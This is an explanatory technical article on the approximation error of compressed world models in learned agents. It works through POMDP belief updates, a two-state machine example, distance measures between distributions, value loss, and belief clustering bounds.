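# Approximation error in the compressed world models of learned AI agents

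## What a compressed world model is and where its error comes from

An AI agent takes in observations and chooses actions, usually to collect reward. Its world model is whatever inside the agent lets it predict what it will observe, or how the world will change, after an action. In current systems, this is usually a neural network trained on video, robot recordings or game play. The agent may use it to compare plans before acting or to practise in simulation, as Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*.

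A world model is nearly always much simpler than the world it represents. Approximation error is the gap between the simplified model's predictions and those of an exact calculation. An agent that acts on a wrong prediction may act badly, so anyone who builds or deploys one has reason to ask how large the gap can get and how much reward the agent can lose as a result.

### Why the model cannot be exact

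*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares an agent that plays a video game from the outside with one that lives inside the environment it is trying to change. The first can hold the whole game in mind, along with every other game it might be playing. The second is smaller than its environment and has no room for a detailed model of it. Its memory is also part of the environment, so an exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the whole agent. *Embedded World-Models*, a longer treatment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same point.

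This argument is informal. A world with enough symmetry or repetition may have a short description that is also perfect. A small agent might also know the true physics and the true starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only roughly, a case MIRI itself raises. An agent smaller than the world could therefore still have a true description of it, but it cannot hold every detail of the world's state or run the description forward in full.

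Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a formal counterpart in *The World Is Bigger!* They treat the agent as an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, running inside a larger computation as a pattern of cells does in Conway's Game of Life. They prove that if the automaton interacts with its surroundings only through its inputs and outputs, it observes its environment only in part. The size of its internal state space limits its capacity, so it cannot produce some input-output behaviours. The proof shows that such behaviours exist, but not whether they include any task that people care about.

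A Bayesian learner starts from a list of candidate worlds and usually assumes that the true one is on the list, an assumption called realizability. This assumption fails for an agent with no room to store the true world. The learner's predictions will still be nearly as good as those of any candidate on its list, provided that candidate's starting probability wasn't too small. This can be measured by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what then happened. If the learner gives a candidate a starting probability of one in a thousand, its total log loss will never exceed that candidate's by more than about 6.9. Even so, MIRI lists several things that can go wrong. The learner's probabilities may be miscalibrated, its opinion may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad. A learner can therefore predict its observations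 well and still have a poor model of what lies behind them.

So the agent has to discard information, and it matters which information it discards. Wentworth's essay *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* describes abstraction as discarding information about a system while keeping reliable predictions about some aspects of it. A street map of New York leaves out potholes, power lines and façades but can still be used to estimate distances. A logic gate on a chip treats both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as a zero, though very occasionally noise in the wires makes the output wrong. Wentworth considers exact abstractions, of the kind found in pure mathematics, unusual. A model's error also depends on the questions it is used to answer, since a street map that is excellent for planning a walk is useless for finding a water main.

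A definition of "model" that required a perfect match would exclude almost every model an agent could have. According to the entry *World model* in an online wiki on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), it is too strict to require that a model exactly mirror the world's structure, or even a coarsened version of it, so the definition needs an error parameter. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) includes one. It defines a world model as any approximation of the probabilities of moving from one state to another in which no probability is off by more than ε. How much this definition requires depends on ε, and with ε = 1 anything counts as a model. Even a small ε allows large relative errors on rare events. A model that gives a one-in-a-thousand accident a probability of one in a hundred is within 0.01 of the true value, but its estimate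 is ten times too high.

### Histories and beliefs

To say what "exact" would mean, theorists use the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the standard account by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, it has six parts:

- a set of hidden states S, a set of actions A and a set of observations Ω;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
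- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance of observing o on arriving in s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for each action in each state.

The next state depends only on the present state and action, but the agent never sees the state. It has only its history of actions and observations, and the latest observation alone can mislead it. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is in a corridor of four cells. Three look identical, and the other is the goal. The robot starts in one of the identical cells, each equally likely, and its moves go in the intended direction 90% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. After two moves east without seeing the goal, it sees the same thing as at the start, but the probability that it is in the easternmost cell has risen from 0.333 to 0.736.

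Histories pile up fast. With |Ω| possible observations and |A| actions, the number of possible histories after t steps is |Ω| × (|Ω| × |A|)^t, as *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts them. The remedy is the belief: the probability distribution over hidden states that follows from the history by Bayes' rule. The agent does not have to keep the history to compute it, because each new belief b′ follows from the previous belief b, the action a and the observation o:

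b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum is the prediction step, which carries the old belief forward through the possible changes of state. Multiplying by O corrects this prediction using what the agent has just observed, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The belief leaves out the order and detail of past events but keeps everything relevant to predicting the future. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probability to every later observation and reward under every later plan. An agent that acts on its belief can therefore do as well as one that remembers everything, which is why *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) calls the summary lossless. This guarantee holds only if the agent computes the belief exactly and from the true probabilities. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*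 (2024) lists both the heavy computation and the need for a known model as limits of the approach.

A belief over |S| states takes |S| − 1 numbers, since the last follows from the rest. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) reports that robots can update beliefs over a million states in real time. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts are enough to produce that many states (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and forty produce about a trillion. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller call the full belief intractable for large problems in this sense, and turn to approximate beliefs.

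Planning is harder still, because the agent needs a good action for every belief it might hold. Suppose it rounds the probability of each state to a multiple of 0.1. With two states there are 11 possible beliefs, with ten states 92,378, and with twenty states about 20 million. Counting only the beliefs that some history can produce does not solve the problem, since that number can grow exponentially with the length of the run. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes that all successful planners reduce the number of beliefs they represent.

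### The two-state machine

A machine that is always in one of two hidden states, A or B, illustrates these quantities. The agent knows that the machine starts in A. At every step the machine switches to the other state with probability 0.1, whatever the agent does, and a sensor then reports its state correctly 85% of the time. The agent either bets on the machine's next state, winning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or passes and collects a sure 0.7. It does not see how its bets turn out, so the sensor is its only evidence.

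The belief is a single number, the probability p that the machine is in A. It starts at 1. Before the report arrives, the prediction step lowers p to 0.9 because the machine may have switched.

- If the report is "A", the two explanations are that the machine is in A and the sensor is right (0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765) or that it is in B and the sensor is wrong (0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015). The new belief is 0.765 ÷ 0.780 = 0.981.
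- If the report is "B", the machine is in A and the sensor is wrong (0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135), or it is in B and the sensor is right (0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085). The new belief is 0.135 ÷ 0.220 = 0.614.

After a report of "B", the machine is still more likely to be in A than in B, because one report from a sensor that errs 15% of the time does not outweigh starting odds of nine to one in favor of A.

The agent can choose its bet from its belief p, the probability that the machine is in A. The machine will be in A at the next step with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. After "A" this is 0.885, well above the 0.7 for passing, so the agent should bet on A. After "B" it is 0.591, so the agent should pass. In general, the agent should bet on A when p is above 0.75, bet on B when p is below 0.25, and pass in between.

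### Four sources of error

A real agent can depart from this calculation in what its summary keeps, how it updates the summary, which probabilities it uses, and how it turns the result into an action. Zhu treats the corresponding engineering problems (encoding, filtering, system identification and planning) as separate subjects.

**Merging different situations.** Suppose the agent's memory holds only the latest report. After "A" then "B", the exact belief is 0.575 and the right move is to pass. After "B" then "B", it is 0.203 and the right move is to bet on B. The agent cannot tell these histories apart, so it must act the same way after both. The best single number it can hold is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by how often each history occurs, which is 0.446. Belief clustering merges situations deliberately, by treating beliefs that lie close together as one. A neural network merges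 them in its latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises the history and whose entries are not labelled as beliefs. In an extreme case given by Zhu, an encoder turns every history into the same constant vector, so the network predicts its own next latent state perfectly even though that state carries no information.

An agent can also introduce error by updating its summary wrongly. Many agents approximate the Bayes update with a particle filter, which represents the belief by a handful of simulated copies of the world. If a filter uses ten copies of the machine, all starting in A and each switching with the correct probability of 0.1, then in about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰) none of them switches at the first step. If the sensor then reports "B", the filter can only reweight copies that are all in A, so the agent's belief that the machine is in A stays at 1, when the exact answer is 0.614.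 This error comes from the update, because the agent's probabilities were right and its memory had room for a better answer.

**Using wrong probabilities.** An agent that takes the sensor to be 95% accurate will end up at the wrong probability, 0.321, after the first "B", even if it updates correctly. This mistake is easy to make with only twenty test readings, because an 85% accurate sensor gets exactly nineteen right about one time in seven, which suggests 95% accuracy.

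**Planning imperfectly.** An agent may hold the exact belief and still act on it badly. A common shortcut is to treat the most likely state as the true one. After the first "B", this leads the agent to bet on A for an expected 0.591 when passing would earn 0.7. The shortcut is harmless when the world is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, because the best controller then acts as if its average estimate of the state were the truth. Elsewhere it usually reduces the expected reward. Stopping the search for a plan early can also reduce reward, but the loss is bounded for value iteration, a method that improves its estimates of future reward in rounds. If it stops once no estimate changes by more than ε between rounds, the resulting behaviour falls short of the best by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor on later rewards, as Kaelbling and colleagues report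 for fully observed problems. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.18. Planning is trivial in the two-state machine, because bets affect neither the machine nor the reports and the best bet for the next step is always the best choice overall. If an agent there bets correctly on what it believes, any remaining loss comes from its belief.

Merging is the only one of these errors that comes from compression alone, and no amount of training removes it while the memory stays the same size. Wrong probabilities come mainly from learning and shrink as data accumulate, though compression adds to them when the model can store only one number where two are needed. Update errors come from both compression and learning. The ten particles are a limit on size, whereas a neural network's update rule may fit its training data poorly. Merging can also cause update errors, because a summary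 that has lost information often lacks what is needed to compute the next summary correctly. Planning errors come from limited computing time. An agent that knew the true physics but could not work out the consequences would make only planning errors.

These sources of error are harder to separate in a trained system than in theory. For example, an agent that skips the prediction step behaves exactly like one that wrongly assumes the machine never switches, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy, which could be more memory, a better update rule, more data or more planning.

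### Three distances between distributions

Measuring how wrong a belief is requires a distance between two probability distributions, and three such distances are in common use. For example, the agent that trusts its sensor too much gives A and B probabilities of 0.321 and 0.679, while the exact belief gives 0.614 and 0.386.

The **L1 distance** is the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, here 0.292 + 0.292 = 0.584. It ranges from 0 to 2. Half of it, here 0.292, is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

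The **KL divergence** is the expected logarithm of the ratio of true to approximate probability, with the expectation taken under the true distribution. Here it is 0.614 × ln(0.614/0.321) + 0.386 × ln(0.386/0.679) = 0.179. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if the approximation assigns zero probability to a possible outcome, as the particle filter did when it assigned probability 1 to A.

The **Wasserstein distance** is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Computing it requires first choosing how far apart the outcomes are. If A and B are one unit apart, 0.292 of the probability has to move one unit, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.292, the same as total variation. The measure is most useful when some errors are closer to the truth than others. For example, if a robot is certainly in cell 1 of a long corridor with cells a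 metre apart, a model that is certain it is in cell 2 and a model that is certain it is in cell 100 both have an L1 distance of 2 and an infinite KL divergence. Their Wasserstein distances are 1 metre and 99 metres.

| Error in the two-state machine | Exact p | Agent's p | L1 | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory holds only the last report, after "B", "B" | 0.203 | 0.446 | 0.485 | 0.130 | 0.243 |
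| Ten particles, none switched, after "B" | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.773 | infinite | 0.386 |
| Sensor taken to be 95% accurate, after "B" | 0.614 | 0.321 | 0.584 | 0.179 | 0.292 |

Pinsker's inequality connects two of the columns by limiting the L1 distance to at most √(2 × KL), with KL in natural logarithms. For the overrated sensor, the limit is √0.358 = 0.599, close to the true distance of 0.584. The inequality is useful in practice because engineers usually train predictive models by maximising the likelihood of the data, which reduces a KL divergence, while many guarantees about reward require a small L1 distance. Because of the square root, halving the limit on L1 distance requires reducing KL to a quarter of its value, and once KL reaches 2 the inequality allows the full L1 range. A small L1 distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence. For example, a model that gives zero probability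 to an event whose true chance is 0.001 can be within 0.002 of the truth in L1 but have an infinite KL divergence from it.

### Value and value loss

What the agent's owner finally cares about is reward. The value of a way of behaving is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

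For the two-state machine, γ is 0.9. The reward at each step is at most 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that always passes earns 7. An agent that saw the machine's true state at every step would win 90% of its bets and earn 9. The best agent that relies on the sensor must earn between 7 and 9.

Value loss is the value an agent forgoes because it acts on its compressed model instead of the exact one. Both values are what the agent would earn in the environment, which may differ from what its model forecasts. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that an agent planning over beliefs seems to receive reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. This is harmless when the beliefs come from a correct model, because the expected reward is then the true one. When the belief is wrong, the forecast can differ from what the agent earns. The agent whose ten particles all stayed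 in A expects 0.9 from a bet on A after the first "B". The bet is really worth 0.591, and by not passing the agent gives up 0.109 on that step, or 0.098 after discounting. A wrong belief does not always cause value loss, however. The agent that overrates its sensor has an L1 error of 0.584 at the same point, but it passes, as the exact agent does, and loses nothing there.

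## Choosing which error to measure

An agent's belief can be badly wrong without reducing the value the agent achieves, so anyone who wants to bound approximation error has to decide which error to bound. The usual choices are the distance between the agent's belief and the exact one, the error in the observations it predicts, and value loss.

### What each measure needs and misses

To calculate belief distance, an evaluator needs the true probabilities, enough computing power to run the exact update, and a way to read the agent's belief. Small simulated worlds meet these conditions, but few other settings do. The measure also does not account for the agent's goals, so it counts errors that could never change a decision.

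Prediction error is easier to obtain because the evaluator only has to compare the agent's forecasts with what the agent then observes. However, the score includes loss from noise that no model could predict. Suppose the exact belief in A is 0.98 and the agent's is 0.80. The next report will be "A" with probability 0.769, and the agent forecasts 0.668. Its expected log loss is 0.565, of which 0.541 is unavoidable, but calculating the unavoidable part requires the exact model. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing two models on the same data, since the unavoidable part is the same for both.

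Prediction error misses mistakes about hidden facts that leave little trace in the observations. If the sensor were right only half the time, a model in which the machine never leaves A would still predict the probabilities of the reports perfectly. An agent using it would always bet on A and eventually win only half its bets, when passing earns 0.7. A model that is accurate one step ahead can also be poor for planning many steps ahead. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three saved versions of a world model on a navigation task. The version with the lowest one-step error reached its distant goals 12% of the time, while another reached them 54% of the time. The versions also differed in how much history they took in, which may explain the result. Researchers call the general problem objective mismatch. Lambert and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model with a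 lower training loss can give worse control, as *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) recounts.

To calculate value loss, an evaluator needs the reward function and the value of the best possible behaviour, which is rarely known. Value loss also doesn't show which part of the agent caused it. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested three objectives for a planner that used a latent world model, and success ranged from 26% to 98%, so someone who saw only the 26% result might have blamed the model.

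### Judging a belief by what it costs

In *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, Poupart and Boutilier argue that designers should judge an approximate belief by how much expected reward the agent loses by using it, not by its KL divergence from the exact belief. They were responding to a method by Boyen and Koller that saves memory by treating groups of variables as independent. Poupart and Boutilier object that an agent may lose a lot of reward by ignoring a weak correlation and none by ignoring a strong one.

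*Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* gives the example of a factory machine that stamps four parts and is faulty with probability 0.5. If the machine is faulty, each of the first two parts is defective with probability 0.8, and each of the last two with probability 0.1. Otherwise these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05. The agent chooses whether to process or reject part 1, and makes a separate choice for part 2. It must process parts 3 and 4 together or reject both. The reward for processing them is 16 if both are sound, 8 if only one is, and −2,000 if neither is, while the reward for rejecting them is 3.3. Suppose the agent can store only one correlation, either between parts 1 and 2 or between parts 3 and 4.

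Forgetting the correlation between parts 1 and 2 changes the probability that both are defective from 0.325 to 0.203. This loses no reward, because neither decision depends on that probability. Forgetting the correlation between parts 3 and 4 changes the probability that both are defective only from 0.00625 to 0.00563. But the expected reward for processing them then appears to be 3.55 when it is really 2.3, so the agent processes them and loses 1.0. The agent should therefore remember the second correlation, but KL divergence is lower if it remembers the first (0.43 compared with 0.56), and L1 distance ranks them the same way. In a test on 1,000 randomly drawn prior distributions, an agent that kept only the first correlation took a wrong action in 520 cases, at an average loss of 0.69.

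The same thing happens in the two-state machine, where betting on A beats passing when the belief in A is above 0.75. Replacing a belief of 0.98 with 0.80 gives a KL divergence of about 0.15, but the agent loses nothing at that step because it bets on A either way. Replacing 0.85 with 0.74 gives a KL divergence of about 0.035, but the agent now passes and gets 0.7 when the bet is worth 0.78, a loss of 0.08.

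This is because the expected reward of any fixed plan is a linear function of the belief. The best plan changes only at certain boundaries, and an error reduces expected reward only if it moves the belief across one. For each plan, Poupart and Boutilier work out which other plans the approximation could make the agent switch to, and how much expected reward the worst switch would lose. Dividing that loss by 1 − γ bounds the total loss over an unlimited run. For example, if the agent's belief in A is never off by more than 0.11, the worst switch loses 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, and the total loss is at most 0.88.

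This method starts from a solved POMDP, and finding the possible switches can take far longer than solving the POMDP did. A follow-up, *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs*, chooses approximations much faster but gives looser bounds. The basic argument also applies to systems that nobody can solve exactly. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) held a world model's total prediction error fixed and moved it between parts of the state. Planning success closely followed the error in the parts relevant to the decision and was only weakly related to the total error.

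### Compression that loses no value

Some compressions cost nothing at all. Poupart and Boutilier, in *Value-directed Compression of POMDPs*, give two sufficient conditions. Write f(b) for the compressed summary of a belief b, and T^{a,o}(b) for the updated belief after action a and observation o. There must be functions R̃ and T̃ such that, for every belief, action and observation,

R(b, a) = R̃(f(b), a)

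f(T^{a,o}(b)) = T̃^{a,o}(f(b))

The first condition requires the summary to give the expected reward for each action. The second requires it to contain enough information to compute the next summary and the probability of the observation, which is part of the update here. If both hold, every policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the same value whether the agent computes that value from the summary or from the full belief.

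Suppose the two-state machine also has a lamp that the agent cannot see, which switches on and off independently of everything else. There are now four hidden states, so the agent needs three numbers to describe its belief. The probability p that the machine is in A still satisfies both conditions, so the agent does not need to track the lamp.

An agent that stores only its current best action fails the second condition. Beliefs of 0.70 and 0.30 both call for passing, so its memory is the same for both. If the next report is "A", the beliefs become 0.917 and 0.745. The agent should then bet on A in the first case and pass in the second, but it can't tell which case it is in.

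A known procedure finds the smallest lossless linear summary. It starts with the reward, adds whatever is needed to predict the current summary one step ahead, and repeats until nothing new is needed. In a test problem about fetching coffee, it reduced a 32-dimensional belief to 7 dimensions without loss. Such savings depend on structure in the problem. If the transition probabilities and rewards were random numbers, a lossless linear compression would almost certainly not exist. When the conditions hold only approximately, the size of the violations gives a bound on value loss, but Poupart and Boutilier suspect that the bound greatly overstates the loss.

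### When the task changes

Value loss depends on the reward, which is an argument for measuring belief distance instead. If passing in the two-state machine gave a reward of 0.85 instead of 0.7, betting on A would be worthwhile only when the belief in A was above 0.9375, and the ranking of the two errors by value loss would reverse.

| Belief in A | L1 | KL | KL of next report | Loss if passing pays 0.7 | Loss if passing pays 0.85 |
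|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 replaced by 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.153 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.034 |
| 0.85 replaced by 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0 |

A small belief distance gives some protection under any reward. If all bets pay between 0 and 1, an agent with an L1 error of d loses at most d on its next bet, whatever the bets are. A compression chosen for one task has no such guarantee, and the agent that forgot the lamp would have no basis for judging a bet on it.

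Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite side. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should spend it on matching the values it will actually use. Their definition concerns the Bellman update, which estimates the value of a state as the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

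(𝒯_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here π is a policy and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. A model is value equivalent to the world if it gives the same update as the world for every policy and function in a chosen set, though it may be wrong about everything else. For example, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that in a maze with a single goal, the value of a cell depends only on its distance from the goal. A model could therefore mix up cells that are equally far from the goal and still get every value right.

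Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent, even when the agent has enough capacity to represent a model that is. In their experiments on small navigation and control tasks, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained by maximum likelihood, especially when capacity was limited.

However, the saving shrinks as the agent must handle more policies and functions. With ten states and four actions, a transition model has 360 free numbers. Matching four independent policies on five independent functions leaves at most 200 of them free. Matching the policies on ten independent functions leaves none, so a model that works for every possible goal must be exact.

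Changing goals also causes problems in practice. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero learns a model by predicting rewards, values and its own choices, a method closely related to value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The model's value predictions grew less accurate over longer horizons even for the agent's usual behaviour, and were worse for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. A new goal may require such sequences. *AnyGoal* (2026) found a similar weakness in a range of world models, which performed poorly on new goals even when their training data had covered the relevant states and actions separately.

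The strongest evidence on the other side comes from agents trained on several goals at once. Letcher and colleagues prove that when the world is finite and deterministic, an agent's exact values for one goal are enough to identify its dynamics, for almost any reward function. If the world is random, their proof requires at least as many goals as states. In an experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm, an agent trained on four goals learned only to move its fingertip to certain positions, but the model recovered from its values was accurate enough to make near-optimal plans for reaching a target velocity. The arm is a small deterministic system, so this result may not carry over to larger or noisier ones.

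A compromise is to list the goals the agent may be given and require the model to do well on the one it handles worst. Farahmand and colleagues' value-aware model learning, which Grimm and colleagues discuss, does something close to this by minimising the error for the worst value function in a chosen set. If the set contains every function whose slope stays below some limit, this amounts to minimising a Wasserstein distance. An evaluator who measures value loss over a broad enough range of goals is therefore measuring a distance between distributions.

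### Worst case or average

Each of these errors varies between histories and has to be summarised as a single figure. That figure can be an average, weighted by how often each history occurs, or a worst case, which is the largest error over all histories.

Average loss and worst loss can be far apart. Suppose an agent in the two-state machine remembers only the latest report. Once the known start no longer matters, its best policy is to bet on the state given in that report. In the long run it does worse than the exact agent on about one step in five, and its average loss is about 0.04 a step. Its worst loss comes when an "A" follows a long run of "B" reports. The exact belief in A is then only 0.43, so the agent's bet is worth 0.446, which is 0.254 less than the 0.7 it would have got by passing.

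An average error is the right measure for predicting how much an agent will earn on a fixed task, or for choosing between two models for that task. But the average must be taken over histories from the agent that will use the model. In the two-state machine, the choice of agent makes no difference because bets do not affect the reports. It did matter for MuZero, whose model was most accurate for the behaviour that produced its training data. When He and colleagues removed the learned policy that normally guides the planner's search towards familiar actions, planning with the model failed completely in two of the three environments.

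A worst-case figure is needed when one failure would be intolerable, as with the −2,000 in the factory, or when an opponent can steer the agent into histories it handles badly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes game models, written as programs by a language model, that passed checks of their predictions on sampled moves and still lost games. Each model got a rarely used rule wrong, which barely affected its average accuracy. Testing on a sample cannot establish a worst case, because the sample may not include the worst history. A worst-case figure therefore has to come from a proof, and it may be far larger than any error the agent will meet. Poupart and Boutilier, whose bounds are worst-case, said they also wanted to know the average error in practice.

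## Grouping similar beliefs

Belief clustering is one of the few kinds of compression simple enough that we can prove a bound on its worst-case error. The designer sets in advance the maximum distance between two beliefs that the agent treats as one.

### The procedure

Clustering takes five steps:

1. Collect beliefs the agent could come to hold, by starting from its initial belief and applying the Bayes update to many sequences of actions and observations.
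2. Choose a distance between beliefs, usually L1, and a radius δ.
3. Pick representatives, so that every collected belief lies within δ of at least one of them.
4. Map each belief to its nearest representative.
5. Plan over the representatives as if they were the states of a fully observed problem. To find where an action leads from a representative, update it for each possible observation and map the result to the nearest representative.

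A simple rule for the third step is to go through the beliefs in order and keep each one that is more than δ away from all those already kept. In the two-state machine, the L1 distance between two beliefs is twice the difference in p, the probability that the machine is in A. With δ = 0.1, the rule therefore drops a belief if its p differs by at most 0.05 from that of a belief already kept. The agent starts with p = 1. After one report p is 0.981 or 0.614, and after two it is 0.978, 0.891, 0.575 or 0.203. The rule keeps 1, 0.614, 0.891 and 0.203 as representatives of the seven beliefs.

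One of these mergers rounds 0.981 to 1. The L1 error is only 0.038, but the KL divergence is infinite because the representative gives state B zero probability. In this machine, the agent is certain of A only until the next prediction step, which lowers p to 0.9. If the machine could never switch, an agent that stored the rounded belief would stay certain of A however often the sensor reported "B", because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

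Choosing representatives away from the extremes avoids this. Suppose the designer divides the range of p into ten cells of width 0.1 and represents each cell by its midpoint. The belief 0.981 then becomes 0.95, which is further away in L1 (0.062) but has a KL divergence of only 0.013. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* represents each cluster by its centroid and penalizes the information lost. An average of beliefs also avoids the problem, since it gives zero probability only to states that have zero probability under every belief in the group.

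### Why nearby beliefs have similar values

A plan is a complete rule for what to do after each possible sequence of observations. For a given plan, let α(s) be the expected total reward of following it when the hidden state is s. The plan's value from a belief b is the average of α(s) weighted by b, Σₛ α(s) b(s), and the optimal value V\*(b) is the highest value that any plan achieves from b.

Now compare two beliefs b and b′, where V\*(b) is the larger value, and let α belong to the best plan at b. The agent could follow the same plan from b′, so V\*(b′) is at least what that plan earns there. Hence

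V\*(b) − V\*(b′) ≤ Σₛ α(s) (b(s) − b′(s)) ≤ maxₛ |α(s)| × ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖b − b′‖₁ is the L1 distance. If no single reward exceeds Rmax in size, no plan's total exceeds Rmax/(1 − γ). This gives the result that Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007), in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, use to approximate the value of one belief by the values of others nearby:

|V\*(b) − V\*(b′)| ≤ Rmax/(1 − γ) × ‖b − b′‖₁

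In the two-state machine, Rmax/(1 − γ) is 10. With ten cells, every belief is within an L1 distance of 0.1 from its cell's midpoint, so its optimal value differs from the midpoint's by at most 1, out of a maximum of 10. Any probability one state gains, the other loses, so the error bound depends only on the difference between the highest and lowest possible total rewards. Because rewards in this machine are never negative, that difference is at most 10, and the bound can be halved to 0.5.

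The loss on a single bet is much smaller. At 0.75, the midpoint of the cell from 0.7 to 0.8, betting on A and passing are both worth 0.7. If the agent passes throughout this cell, it loses the most at a belief of 0.8, where the bet is worth 0.74 and the loss is 0.04. If it bets throughout, it loses the most at 0.7, where the bet is worth 0.66 and the loss is again 0.04. By symmetry, the worst loss is the same in the cell from 0.2 to 0.3. The other eight cells cause no loss, because a single action is best everywhere within each of them. Over a whole run, the agent can lose at most 0.04/(1 − 0.9) = 0.4.

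Eight cells of width 0.125 would do better than ten, because the points where the best action changes, 0.25 and 0.75, fall exactly on cell boundaries. The one-step loss is then zero everywhere, even though the largest L1 error rises from 0.1 to 0.125. Where the boundaries lie can thus matter more than how many cells there are, but placing them well requires already knowing the best policy. Grover and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Adaptive Belief Discretization for POMDP Planning*, replace the uniform grid with one that adapts to the problem, and work out how much memory the planner needs to keep its value error within a given limit.

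These losses are for an agent that keeps its exact belief and rounds it only when it acts. If the agent stores the representative and updates from that, each rounding error carries into the next update, and the errors may fade or build up over many steps.

Rounding inside the planner's own calculation also has a price. Hsu and colleagues analyse a planner that searches forward from the current belief through possible actions and observations. At each depth it keeps a list of beliefs it has already evaluated. When it meets a new belief within δ of one on the list, it reuses the old value and goes no further. It stops altogether at depth h, since discounting makes later rewards small. The error in its estimate of the starting value is at most

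γ Rmax δ/(1 − γ)² + γʰ Rmax/(1 − γ)

The factor (1 − γ) is squared because a search can reuse a value that was itself computed from reused values. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, one reuse adds an error of up to 1, and the discounted total over all depths is up to 9, where values range up to 10. To guarantee an error of at most 1, the planner needs δ = 0.0056 and a depth of 29. The two-state machine then needs about 180 representatives instead of ten.

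Guaranteeing good behaviour takes even more representatives. If the planner's estimates are within ε of the truth, an agent that acts on them by looking one step ahead loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18ε here. Using this bound, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would take over 3,000 representatives, but the exact calculation shows that ten already keep the loss to 0.4. The guarantee takes so many more because the theorem has to cover every problem with the same reward limit and discount, including those where each small error changes a decision.

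### How many representatives a problem needs

The two-state machine's beliefs lie on a line, so they are easy to cover with a grid. With n hidden states, a grid of step 0.1 has C(n + 9, 10) points, where C denotes the binomial coefficient. Ten yes-or-no facts already produce 1,024 states, which makes the grid far too large to enumerate.

| Hidden states | Beliefs on a grid of step 0.1 | L1 distance from the uniform belief to the nearest grid point |
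|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 11 | 184,756 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | about 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.98 |

The last column shows that the grid also gets worse as it grows. A grid point can give positive probability to at most ten states. If an agent considers all 1,024 states equally likely, the nearest grid point is therefore almost as far from its belief as two distributions can be.

An agent never meets most of these beliefs, so Hsu and colleagues consider only the reachable ones, which some sequence of actions and observations can produce from the initial belief. Counting them doesn't help if there are infinitely many, as *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) explains, so the usual measure is the covering number, the smallest number of representatives needed for every reachable belief to be within a distance δ of one of them. Hsu and colleagues prove that their forward search takes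 time roughly proportional to the square of this number when the numbers of states, actions and observations are fixed.

Hsu and colleagues' main example is Tag, in which a robot chases a target around a grid of 29 cells. The robot knows its own position but sees the target only when both are in the same cell. The problem has 870 states, and researchers considered it a serious challenge until a planner solved it in under a minute, two years after its introduction. Hsu and colleagues first checked whether the reachable beliefs had far fewer than 870 dimensions, and found that they had at least 860. The covering number better explains the planner's speed. Since the robot always knows where it is, any one belief spreads its probability over about 29 states, and the reachable beliefs form a collection of small spaces instead of one large one.

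This explains why Tag is easier than its 870 states suggest, but not why actual planners are so fast. The bound on Tag's covering number is 30 × (30/δ)³⁰, or about 6 × 10⁷⁵ for δ = 0.1. Hsu's group solved Tag in under five seconds with a planner that sampled beliefs selectively, so either the true covering number is far below the bound or a good planner needs to cover only a small part of the reachable space.

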